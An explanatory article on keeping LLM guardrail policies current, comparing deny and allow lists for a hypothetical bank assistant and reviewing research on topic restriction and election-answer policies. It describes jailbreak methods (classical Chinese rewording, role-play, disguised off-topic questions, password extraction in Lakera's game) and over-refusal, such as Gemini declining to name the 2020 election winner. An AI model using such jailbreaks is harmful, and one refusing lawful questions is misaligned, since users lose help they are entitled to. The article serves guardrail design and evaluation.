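# Keeping the safety rules of a language model up to date, and deciding which subjects it should avoid

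## What a guardrail policy is and why it goes out of date

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft documents and write code. Many companies that offer one to the public add a guardrail, which is a check outside the model that reads the user's requests, the model's answers or both, and allows, blocks or redirects them. The guardrail enforces a policy, which is a set of written rules, with definitions and examples, on what to allow and block. Some rules cover harmful content, such as instructions for making explosives. Others are topic restrictions, which stop the model from discussing a whole subject, even when a question about it is harmless.

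Policies and guardrails need regular updates because people find new harmful things to ask for and new ways to word old requests. Each update can also block honest questions.

A bank might run an assistant on its website that customers ask about card payments, overdrafts and lost passwords. Some users might then start asking for help with illegal gambling, a subject nobody considered when the bank wrote its policy. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case, in which a bank found gambling requests in its traffic that had been let through by a guardrail the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies runs for business customers.

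General-purpose chatbots have the same gap. The Guardian tested five of them in an investigation that the OECD's *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards* (2026) dates to 8 March 2026. ABP Live's *AI Chatbots Now Suggest Illegal Casinos* reports that simply asking for the "best" online casinos brought up sites not authorised to operate in the UK. Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* reports that three quarters of replies recommended sites without a European licence. The Guardian was one of its partners, so the two reports are probably not independent.

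### The parts of a deployed system

The main model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests. *Large Language Model Safety*, a survey by Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024), calls this internal protection because it changes the model itself. A guardrail is an external safeguard that leaves the model unchanged. Trained refusals are expensive to update, as Ming and colleagues note, and without a guardrail, nothing else stops a user who gets past them. Shi and colleagues also warn that a system that relies too heavily on its guardrail has little protection left if the guardrail fails. A bank that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot retrain it, but it can change the guardrail.

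A guardrail relies mainly on safety classifiers, which are trained models, usually smaller than the one they protect, that label text as allowed or not allowed. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once alongside the Claude models, each detecting one kind of harm. When a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that the model receives along with the conversation). It stops the reply only in a narrow set of cases.

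The policy is the text that these classifiers are supposed to apply, and it can be long. The default policy in *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail that operators can adapt to their own rules, has 8 main areas, 27 categories beneath them and more than 80 specific types of risk. To be usable in hard cases, an entry also has to say where the harm stops. The gambling entry that Ming and colleagues print covers coaching people in betting strategy, working out stakes and odds for them, helping them cheat, and presenting gambling as a way to earn a living. It exempts discussion of gambling as a social phenomenon, analysis for regulators or fraud teams, and anything that discourages gambling. The test is whether a text advances gambling, whatever words it uses.

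Editing this text does not necessarily change what the classifier does. Many classifiers learn a fixed set of categories from labelled examples, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these need retraining or relabelling before they can handle a new category. Giving such a classifier the new rules when it is used may not help much. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a trial that gave Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. It did worse on all four parts of the test than the general-purpose model Meta had built it from. The trial used social media posts, but the difficulty is likely to be similar for conversations with an assistant.

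The last kind of policy is a simple list. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the documentation for a guardrail service from Amazon's cloud business, describes separate filters for words and for denied topics. A word filter checks for particular words and phrases, while a denied-topic filter has to recognise a subject however the user phrases it. Both are deny lists, which name what the operator forbids. An allow list instead names the only subjects the operator permits.

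Suppose a user asks the bank's assistant which casino sites accept a bank transfer without asking for identification. Amazon's service runs all input checks at the same time to reduce the wait. The bank's word filter lists some well-known illegal casinos, but the request names none of them. The input classifier has categories for fraud, violence and self-harm but not for gambling, so it labels the request as allowed. The request then reaches the main model, which may decline because of its training. If the model instead writes a list of sites, the answer goes through a second round of checks. The word filter finds a match because the answer names casinos on its list, and the user receives a fixed message instead. According to AWS, the bank still pays for the unseen answer, whereas it pays only for the check when the input check blocks a request. If gambling had been on the bank's list of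 denied topics, the input check would have blocked this request.

### New wording and new subjects

Ming and colleagues base their account of the problem on a distinction between two ways a guardrail can go out of date. Either a familiar harm takes a new form, or a new harm appears in an ordinary form.

A jailbreak is a way of wording or framing a request so that it gets past the safeguards. It usually gives the request a new form. One recent technique rewrites the request in classical Chinese, so that "I would like to know how to make a certain prohibited substance" is expressed in archaic vocabulary and compressed syntax, perhaps with a few humble phrases. The classifier was trained on many requests about prohibited substances, but almost none written this way. The attack subject (what the request is about, as distinct from how the user words it) has not changed.

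Ming and colleagues give an example of a new subject in which a user asks about Sic Bo, a casino dice game. The user wants to know whether pyramid betting or flat betting is the more scientific way to manage money. The question contains no code, invented character or odd grammar. It reads like a question about personal finance, and a classifier whose training never covered help with gambling has no basis for treating it as anything else.

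This is why the second kind of failure triggers no alert. Tools that search for jailbreaks look for text that differs from normal traffic, but this text does not differ in the way they measure. A reviewer reading the log of blocked requests will not find it either, because the guardrail never blocked it. The user got what he wanted, so he will not complain. Ming and colleagues write that, in practice, such gaps are discovered mainly through the businesses that use the guardrail.

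They also ran a comparison with AdaptiveGuard, a rival system that updates itself when a detector marks incoming requests as unusual. The detector marked no requests on two new subjects (false claims about which country a territory belongs to, and dangerous safety advice in a confident tone), so the system never learned them. It marked only 20 to 60% of each batch of requests for the gambling material and the three jailbreak techniques. Such a detector can therefore catch some new subjects, and gambling has its own vocabulary, which may help. For the bank, a detector that catches part of the traffic would still be much better than waiting for somebody to notice a new subject.

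An outside supplier can do some of the updating. AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters to handle new kinds of attack, and its customers don't have to do anything. These updates help more with new wording, which tends to affect all customers, than with a subject that matters to one bank but is missing from its policy. AWS also advises customers to keep testing their own guardrails.

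### Counting the errors

A guardrail can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a legitimate one, and each failure has its own rate. The table gives invented figures for 200 requests about gambling sent to the bank's assistant after the bank added a gambling classifier.

| Request | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for help with illegal gambling | 30 | 10 | 40 |
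| Legitimate question about gambling | 16 | 144 | 160 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail lets through, which here is 10 of 40, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, which is 16 of 160, or 10%.

The F1 score combines two other shares into one number from 0 to 100. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail catches, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were harmful, here 30 of 46, or 65.2%. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

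F1 = 2 × 75 × 65.2 / (75 + 65.2) = 69.8

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A guardrail that blocked only one request, correctly, would have perfect precision but an F1 score below 5 out of 100.

F1 is convenient for ranking classifiers, but it treats a missed harmful request and a wrongly blocked customer as equally bad, though the bank may consider one worse. The score also depends on the proportion of harmful requests in the test. If 160 of the 200 requests had been harmful and 40 legitimate, the same guardrail with the same two error rates would have scored 84.5.

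Ming and colleagues tested the version of Sangfor's guardrail that went into production at the end of March 2026 on 357 harmful and 399 benign gambling items. The subject was unfamiliar to the classifier, which led it to miss most of the harmful items. It caught 42.58% of them and wrongly blocked 17.79% of the benign ones, for an F1 score of 52.42%. The same version scored 84.13% on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, but the unfamiliar form of these requests led it to block most of them, harmful or not. It caught 97.38% of the attacks and also blocked 66.87% of the harmless role-play requests. The score stayed high partly because harmful items outnumbered harmless ones by about two to one.

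These are a company's measurements of its own product, and the test items come mostly from cases the guardrail got wrong in live traffic, so everyday error rates are probably lower. Guardrails other than Sangfor's also have the gambling gap. Eight publicly available guardrail models scored between 7.02 and 84.24 on the same items. Language explains part of that spread, because the traffic mixed Chinese and English and the weakest models work mainly in English.

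Without retraining the classifier, an operator can often adjust its threshold, the score above which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more harm but also turns away more customers. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes this trade-off and notes that, at any threshold, a classifier can cover only the categories and labelled examples its makers gave it.

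### The bank's choice

The quickest way to handle the gambling requests is for the bank to add gambling to its denied topics. The assistant then replies to every mention of gambling with a fixed message.

Some of the customers who mention gambling want to stop. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Block gambling payments with your bank* suggests that people who feel they spend too much on gambling have their bank block gambling payments. A customer who asks the assistant how to set up a block is following the regulator's advice, but under the ban she gets the same message as the man looking for a casino that skips identity checks.

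If the filter recognises every mention of gambling, the ban stops all 40 harmful requests in the table and all 160 legitimate ones. The miss rate falls to zero, the false positive rate rises to 100%, and F1 drops to 33.3. The bank may not notice this if it looks only at its overall figures. Suppose these 200 requests are among 20,000 received in a month, and the guardrail handles the rest correctly. The ban then blocks every legitimate request about gambling, but the overall false positive rate is only 0.8% (160 of 19,960 legitimate requests).

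The alternative is a rule that separates the two groups, which is harder to write than it looks. GamCare's *Everything You Need to Know About Bank Gambling Blocks* explains that a bank recognises gambling payments by a code for the merchant's line of business, so the block can miss a payment if the operator uses a different code. One customer may therefore ask how a casino payment got past the block on her card, while another may ask how to get one past it. The first question is a near-boundary benign example, meaning a legitimate request on the same subject as a harmful one, and it shares almost all its words with the second.

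To tell them apart, the bank needs a definition, examples of each and a test. At Sangfor, adding one new threat by hand took between a few days and a couple of weeks. The finished rule will also have loopholes. Ming and colleagues exempt academic analysis of probability from their gambling rule, so they have to check separately for betting guides presented as academic analysis. A ban on the whole subject doesn't have this loophole, because it applies whatever purpose the user states.

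## Limiting an assistant to the subjects it is for

The bank's ban on gambling is one entry on a deny list. The bank could instead use an allow list, which would permit questions about accounts, cards and passwords and exclude everything else. An allow list would have excluded illegal gambling from the start, even though nobody had thought of it. It would also exclude the next harmful subject, if that subject was unrelated to banking.

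An allow list does not prevent harm within the permitted subjects. If passwords are a permitted subject, for example, a thief can ask about them to get into somebody else's account.

The two lists also go out of date for different reasons. The bank has to add to a deny list when users find a new harmful subject, which it cannot predict, and to an allow list when it launches a product, on a date it knows in advance. If somebody forgets to update the deny list, the assistant gives harmful answers and nobody complains. A missed update to the allow list is easier to find because the assistant turns away customers who ask about the new product. Some of them will complain, and the rest will show up in the log of blocked requests.

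Limiting an assistant to its intended subjects can help prevent regulatory breaches as well as harm. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant in clinical research software that is meant to explain how to configure the system. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, its answer could breach regulations even if the answer is correct. A bank's assistant that recommends investments could cause a similar problem.

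Operators often use both lists together. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. A language model first sorts each message as on-topic or off-topic, so the assistant doesn't search the documentation for irrelevant ones. The model allows greetings and questions about submissions, data formats, structural biology methods and a few related subjects, and it rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. This works because the help desk has a narrow job, whereas the operator of a general-purpose chatbot has to rely mainly on a deny list.

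### A scope statement for the bank

Suppose the bank writes this allow list for its assistant:

> You help customers with current accounts, overdrafts, card payments and online banking passwords. Answer only questions on these subjects. Reply to anything else with "I can only help with accounts, cards and passwords."

The table shows how the assistant would handle eight invented requests if it followed this statement exactly. The last column shows how it would handle them if the bank instead used a deny list that contains only gambling.

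| Request | Scope statement | Deny list |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you charge me for my overdraft?" | Answered | Answered |
| "Hello, is anyone there?" | Refused, wrongly | Answered |
| "And how long does that take?" (after a question about a card refund) | Depends on whether the check includes earlier messages | Answered |
| "Which casinos take a bank transfer without ID?" | Refused | Refused |
| "How do I block gambling payments on my card?" | Answered | Refused, wrongly |
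| "I've gambled away the rent and I can't go on." | Refused, wrongly | Refused, wrongly |
| "What interest does your new savings account pay?" | Refused, wrongly | Answered |
| "My mother is in hospital. How do I reset her password without her finding out?" | Answered, wrongly | Answered, wrongly |

The scope statement gets at least four requests wrong and the deny list gets three wrong. This comparison makes the deny list look better than it is, because the table's only harmful subject outside banking is one the bank already knows about. If a user asked where to buy a fake driving licence, the scope statement would block the request, but the deny list would let it through.

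The most serious failure is the reply to the customer who has lost the rent money. She may be in danger, but she receives a message about accounts, cards and passwords. A model with good judgement would probably ignore its instructions here, but the bank shouldn't count on that.

### Relying on the system prompt

The cheapest way to apply the statement is to put it in the system prompt and trust the main model to follow it. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden behaviour and gave a fixed reply for anything out of scope, along with a few examples. They then put three kinds of question to each assistant: permitted questions, 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions after a language model had rewritten them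 to look like part of the assistant's normal work. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Permitted questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% |
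| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% |

Two of the models kept to their scope on nearly every question. The cheaper models from the same companies did much worse, though in different ways. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the permitted questions, while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered almost every undisguised exam question. These results matter because a bank may well choose a cheap model for a simple help desk. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

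The test was probably easier than real traffic. Exam questions look nothing like messages to a bank. The permitted questions came from ChatGPT, and Lei and colleagues kept only those that all three annotators judged to be in scope, which would tend to remove doubtful cases like several in the bank's table.

A longer system prompt helps a model refuse off-topic questions, up to a point. Llama 3.3 refused 18.38% of undisguised off-topic questions when the prompt had one paragraph, 84.64% when it had six and 70.69% when it had eight. Lei and colleagues also found that a Mistral model answered 90.57% of permitted questions with the shortest prompt but only 71.73% with the longest, although they conclude that length has little effect on how models handle such questions.

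They also tried adding a reminder after each user message, which told the model to go back to its system prompt before deciding. Llama 3.3 then refused 85.43% of the disguised questions, up from 4.21%, and still answered 98.29% of the permitted ones. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of permitted questions, up from 3%. An operator therefore has to test such a change on the model it uses, and count how many permitted questions the model refuses as well as how many disguised ones.

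Earlier messages can also weaken the limit. In a test with a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.60% of undisguised off-topic questions at first, but only 52.99% after it had answered one disguised question. This is one reason to put a separate check in front of the model.

### Topic rules in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA that lets developers write topic rules as short scripts. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes how these rules work:

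1. The developer writes sample messages under a label, such as "ask about cooking", and a rule for what the assistant should do when a message gets that label.
2. When a user writes something, the toolkit picks out similar samples and shows them to a language model, which labels the new message.
3. If the label matches a rule, the toolkit follows the rule.
4. If no rule matches, the language model decides what to do next.

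Because of the last step, the toolkit does not automatically refuse a subject that has no rule. A developer who writes rules only for forbidden subjects therefore has a deny list, which does not cover any subject the developer left out.

NVIDIA's *Topical Rails* demonstrates the method on an assistant that answers questions about company policy. With general instructions alone, the assistant declines to explain how to cook an apple pie, but starts to cooperate when the user claims that the company policy includes apple pie recipes. NVIDIA then adds a cooking label with two sample questions about pasta, and a rule to refuse messages that fit the label. The assistant now declines the same message, although neither sample mentions pie or company policy.

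That refusal took 3.04 seconds and four calls to a language model, to check the message, label it, write the refusal and check the refusal. NVIDIA also warns that results depend strongly on the number and quality of the samples. The bank could have one label for questions about finding casinos and another for questions about blocking gambling payments, with a different rule for each. It would need plenty of samples for both, because the two kinds of question share many words.

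NeMo also offers a simpler check, which uses a single prompt to have a language model decide whether to let a message through. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025), in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, tested it in a system meant to accept only questions about law, finance and health. With GPT-4o mini, the check accepted 72.57% of the permitted questions and rejected 88.11% of all others. The researchers also had the same model sort questions by subject, using their own prompt. It sorted 95.70% of the permitted questions correctly and rejected 87.85% of the rest. NeMo's check therefore rejected far more permitted questions, while blocking only 0.26 percentage points more of the others.

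Most of the off-topic material in this test was abusive text, which is easy to recognise, but the better prompt rejected only 45.31% of 128 harmless off-topic questions about machine learning. Off-topic questions in ordinary language are harder to spot, and new attack subjects are often phrased that way.

### Denied topics in commercial products

Cloud providers offer the deny list as a setting, such as Amazon's denied topics or the custom categories in Microsoft's Azure, so the operator doesn't have to write scripts. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, cite both among guardrails that rely on hand-picked examples or lists of banned subjects. They argue that such guardrails block too many legitimate requests and adapt poorly. They didn't test either product, so the bank would have to run its own test to find out whether this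 is true of a particular service.

The bank could also deny a narrower topic than "gambling", such as help with finding casinos or placing bets. The assistant could then help the customer who wants to block her gambling payments, if the filter could distinguish her request from the denied ones. The narrower topic would need more careful testing than the broad one.

Some products accept written guidelines instead of a list of topics. NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* includes a sample set for a customer service agent. Most of the lines prohibit subjects such as personal advice, other companies' products, politics and religion. One line forbids answering anything unrelated to company policies, which effectively makes the set an allow list. The final line permits small talk, so the agent can respond to a greeting.

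When the product labels a message off-topic, the user gets a fixed refusal and the main model never receives the message. The product checks only what users write, so it cannot catch an answer in which the main model goes off-topic by itself.

### Trained off-topic classifiers

NVIDIA's product uses a classifier trained only for this task. Chua and two colleagues had earlier published a three-step method for building such a classifier before an assistant has any users. Two of the three researchers worked at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which has used their classifier internally since September 2024.

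They first described the misuse in words, defining a request as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the scope set by the system prompt. They also listed difficult cases, including very short messages, messages in several languages and deliberate attempts to get around the limits.

They then had GPT-4o write more than 2 million pairs, each with a system prompt and a user's request. Half of the requests were to be on-topic and half off-topic. To keep the pairs varied, they changed the field, the style and the length, and added random words to the instructions.

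In the last step, they trained two small classifiers on such pairs. One, a cross-encoder, reads the system prompt and the request as a single text. The other, a bi-encoder, turns each into numbers separately, then compares them. Both give a probability that the request is off-topic, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking. Because the system prompt is part of the input, the bank could add savings accounts to its scope statement without retraining the classifier.

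The next table gives precision and recall for off-topic requests, measured on 17,201 pairs that the classifiers had not seen in training.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini as a classifier, without examples | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, with instructions to refuse off-topic requests | 94% | 97% |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 94% | 63% |
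| Similarity between the two texts | 97% | 42% |
| ColBERT, a model that scores relevance | 72% | 73% |
| The same cross-encoder before training | 53% | 93% |

The gap between 99% and 95% precision matters when most requests are legitimate. If half of the test pairs were off-topic, these figures imply that the cross-encoder wrongly blocked about 1% of legitimate requests and GPT-4o mini about 5.2%. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 are off-topic. Both methods catch 495 of those. The cross-encoder also blocks 95 legitimate requests, while GPT-4o mini blocks about 495, so about half of the requests GPT-4o mini blocks are legitimate.

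The bank's real figures would probably be worse for both, since GPT-4o wrote the test requests as well as the training requests. The classifiers also did well on pairs written by other language models, but real customers may write differently from any of these models. Chua and colleagues worked mainly in English and with single messages, so a follow-up such as "And how long does that take?" remains a problem. They also note that "off-topic" loses its meaning when a system prompt permits almost anything.

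Chua and colleagues also tested the classifiers on collections of harmful requests. On one of these, HarmBench, the bi-encoder caught 99% and the cross-encoder 83%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because they paired each harmful request with a random system prompt, so nearly all of the requests were off-topic as well as harmful. The test didn't include cases like the mother's password, where a harmful request is on-topic.

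No one seems to have independently retested the GovTech classifier, but later work covers some of its gaps. According to *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, NVIDIA's description of the classifier in its product, the model receives the whole conversation and judges the last message in context, so it should handle the question about how long a refund takes. NVIDIA trained it on 1,080 artificial conversations, with about four off-topic messages inserted into each. For the test set, two experts wrote 100 off-topic messages for conversations about banking.

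That would be useful to a bank, but NVIDIA gives no scores. It also contradicts itself, saying in one place that the training data did not include banking and in another that banking was one of the nine fields it covered.

Much simpler classifiers can also filter out off-topic questions. Šléher and colleagues trained one that relies mainly on word counts and takes under 4 milliseconds per question, compared with 667 for a call to GPT-4o mini. They had no off-topic examples to train it on, so they rejected any question that it couldn't place in law, finance or health with enough confidence. With the confidence threshold at 0.75, it placed 93.67% of permitted questions correctly and rejected 73.33% of off-topic ones. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased the share of off-topic questions rejected to 91.25%, but reduced the share of permitted questions placed correctly to 84.49%.

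Operators who run their own model can try to build the limit into it. When Lei and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 permitted and off-topic questions, its refusal rate on undisguised off-topic questions fell from 59.57% to 2.91%. Activation steering, which adjusts the numbers inside the model while it produces an answer, worked better. With steering, the same model, acting as a bank assistant, refused 70.31% of undisguised off-topic questions, up from 50.00%, but it answered fewer permitted ones (91.43%, down from 97.14%). *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies a similar technique to models that also process images, and reports a better balance between wrongly answering and wrongly refusing than the alternatives it tested. A bank that rents its model usually can't use either approach.

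### Whether a narrow assistant is harder to attack

Besides keeping out unwanted subjects, an allow list might make an assistant harder to manipulate in general. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, tested this with an online game run by their employer, the AI security company Lakera. Players try to make a language model reveal a password, and each level has different defences.

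For about five weeks in late 2024, the game randomly assigned each player one of three versions and one of three OpenAI models. The general version was an open-ended chatbot, the topic version would discuss only certain subjects, and the summarisation version only summarised text. The data cover 15,448 players and 279,675 prompts. The table gives the average number of levels that players solved, so a lower number means a stronger defence.

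| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Topic | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Summarisation | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Players solved fewer levels in both restricted versions, whichever model they faced. Limiting the subjects cut the number by 7% for GPT-3.5, 25% for GPT-4o mini and 21% for GPT-4. Random assignment makes it likely that the restriction caused the difference. The effect is modest, though, and getting a password out of a model is different from getting help with gambling.

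The pattern reversed at the hardest level, which combined several defences. Of the players who attempted it, 2.9% succeeded in the general version, 6.3% in the summarisation version and 6.4% in the topic version. This may be because the restricted versions had already eliminated weaker players, but the result is still a reason not to expect much from restriction alone.

The experiment did not test whether the restriction makes the assistant less useful to honest users. Pfister and colleagues ran 1,000 ordinary prompts through the defences, along with 60 legitimate ones written to trigger them by mistake, but only in the general version. They found that strict security instructions in the system prompt made answers shorter and changed their content, even when the model did not refuse. A long scope statement could have a similar effect, which the bank would miss if it only counted refusals.

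They also estimated that ending a conversation after three suspicious messages would stop 75% of the attacks that had got past all the separate defences. The bank should be careful about copying this. Its first scope statement flags greetings and questions about savings, so a few harmless messages could lock a customer out.

### The bank's second draft

Most of the failures in the bank's table come from the wording of the statement, and the bank can fix those cheaply:

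> You help customers with current accounts, savings accounts, overdrafts, card payments and online banking passwords. Greetings and small talk are fine. Judge each message together with the ones before it. If a customer seems distressed or has lost control of their gambling, send the support message and offer to connect them with a member of staff. Reply to anything else with "I can only help with accounts, cards and passwords."

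The support message is a fixed text with phone numbers for a crisis line and a gambling helpline. Someone who pretends to be distressed gets only those numbers and an offer to talk with staff, so an attacker gains very little from the exception.

If the bank also puts an off-topic classifier in front of the model, the classifier needs the same exceptions, or it will block the distressed customer's message before the model can respond. Without the earlier messages in the conversation, it will also block the question about the refund, however well the bank words its statement. The bank has to add each new product to the statement before launch, and the easiest way to make sure of this is to put it on the launch checklist.

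The request to reset the mother's password still gets through, because passwords have to stay on the list of allowed subjects. To stop it, the bank needs a rule against helping people get into accounts that aren't theirs, with exceptions for those who have legal authority to act for a relative. The bank would have to write definitions and collect examples for this rule, just as it would have for a rule about gambling.

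## Deciding how to treat controversial but lawful subjects

Under the bank's second draft, the assistant declines a question about an election with the same sentence it uses for a question about cooking. That is adequate for most customers. But a customer might ask whether the bank closes people's accounts because of their political views. This question is lawful and harmless, and it is within the assistant's scope because it is about accounts. A careless answer could still end up in a newspaper, and the quickest way for the bank to prevent such an answer is to add politics to its denied topics.

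### Three reasons for avoiding a subject

An operator may avoid a subject because it is irrelevant to the product, because people dispute it, or because answers about it could be dangerous. A bank's deny list might read "recipes, politics, abortion, cryptocurrency, fake documents", with no reason listed for any entry.

The missing reasons make the list hard to update. If the bank starts selling a cryptocurrency fund, the person who maintains the list has to decide whether to delete the cryptocurrency entry. They should delete it if a colleague added it because the bank had no such product, but keep part of it if the colleague added it because of a wave of fraud.

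| Reason | Example | When to review the entry | Result if the assistant answers anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Recipes | The product changes | A customer gets a recipe from a bank |
| Disputed | Abortion law | The law or the public argument changes | The bank seems to take a side |
| Dangerous | Fake identity documents | Users find a new way to do harm | Somebody may commit fraud |

The last column affects how strictly the bank should block each subject. The bank can justify blocking some probably harmless requests about fake documents in order to miss fewer harmful ones, but it can't justify doing so for recipes. A filter with one threshold for the whole list will be too lax for fake documents or too strict for everything else.

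A mixed list is also hard to defend to customers. Someone who asks about abortion law gets the same reply as someone who wants a forged passport, and may conclude that the bank disapproves of the question. The bank can honestly explain that it only deals with banking. A general assistant covers almost every subject, so its operator has to admit to avoiding a dispute and explain why.

### Replies other than refusal

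*AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares how the large chatbot companies handle election questions. It finds four approaches: putting facts from a trusted source into the answer, answering neutrally, sending the user to an outside source, and refusing. An operator can also present several views, hand the conversation to a person, or answer minors differently. The table shows where each approach might fit in three products.

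| Reply | Bank assistant | School tutor | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Political questions unrelated to banking | Requests to recommend a party | Dangerous requests only |
| Give neutral facts with sources | "Do you close accounts over political views?" | "How do other countries regulate abortion?" | "When does voter registration close?" |
| Present several views | Rarely | "Should the voting age be 16?" | "Should the voting age be 16?" |
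| Hand over to a person | A customer who says the bank closed her account for this reason | A pupil who says she is pregnant | Usually a helpline, because no staff are on hand |
| Answer minors differently | Questions about children's accounts | Nearly every answer | Users who are, or seem to be, under 18 |

Refusal limits the tutor most, because pupils have to study disputed subjects for their exams. Presenting several views suits questions about values, such as what the voting age should be. It is a mistake when the question has a settled answer, because a pupil who asks who won an election would conclude that nobody knows.

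Answering minors differently requires identifying which users are minors. A school has its pupils' ages on file, but a general assistant often has to estimate a user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. These principles can only help teenagers the system identifies as teenagers, and adults it misidentifies as teenagers get the restricted answers.

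### Google's limits on election questions

Google developed a broad restriction on election answers over several years. In December 2023 it announced that it would limit such answers from its chatbot, now called Gemini. 9to5Google (2024) reported that Gemini then responded that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and sent users to Google Search. Google said it did not block every election question, but gave no examples of permitted ones.

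Before the 2024 US election, Google applied similar limits to other products, including AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. It said that voters need current information and that the technology can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks. This is a reason to be careful with polling places and live results, but it doesn't explain why Gemini also refused that year to say who had won the 2020 presidential election, which was long settled.

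Google has since relaxed the limits in Gemini. Prem and Kshirsagar, writing in October 2026, report that the company now allows answers to election questions. On its current elections page, *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, Google promises neutral answers that offer a range of perspectives when somebody asks for an opinion. Richardson, the Google vice president responsible for trust and safety, describes tools for Search and Gemini in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026). They supply registration deadlines and polling places from official data, and live results from the Associated Press. Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies some of the data, says in *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) that the voting information would reach Search first and Gemini soon afterwards.

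Google's AI search products have been less consistent. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that around 2 February 2026, partway through a test of voters' questions, Google began to replace its summaries with lists of links. Answers averaged 224.5 words before the change and had nine words after it. In spot checks, Google still provided summaries for questions on other subjects.

A larger audit found a similar pattern. WashU (2026), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, describes 55,393 searches on trending topics that researchers ran in March and April 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 7.5% of political searches and 39.9% of science searches, compared with 13.7% of all searches. Some of this gap may come from the wording of the searches rather than their subject. Nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of the rest, and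 people may type politicians' names more often than they ask questions about them.

On 28 October 2026, six days before the midterm elections, TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026) reported that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, would not say who won the 2020 presidential election. It referred users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while Gemini named Joe Biden.

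According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'*, Google said that it checks answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records, and that a "technical gap" had affected answers about 2020. AI Mode's output attributed the problem to safety filters for sensitive election topics, but a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence. No evidence of political interference has emerged. Still, after two years of deliberate refusals on the same question, users could not tell whether they were seeing a technical fault or a policy.

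The case for caution is nevertheless serious. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on an ongoing study of seven chatbots and AI search tools by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. On these questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared the results with those from the web version and found them similar.

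States United found far fewer errors. In its first round, in late 2025, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual mistake, and in the second it found none. That round covered only three states and a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't rule out the problems in the October study. It counted omissions separately and found that ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor.

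These errors are a good reason to send voters to an official source, but a weak reason to tell them nothing. ChatGPT already mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers when asked for the nearest polling place, which it can't know without an address, compared with 33.6% of its answers to the other questions.

### OpenAI's rules on disputed subjects

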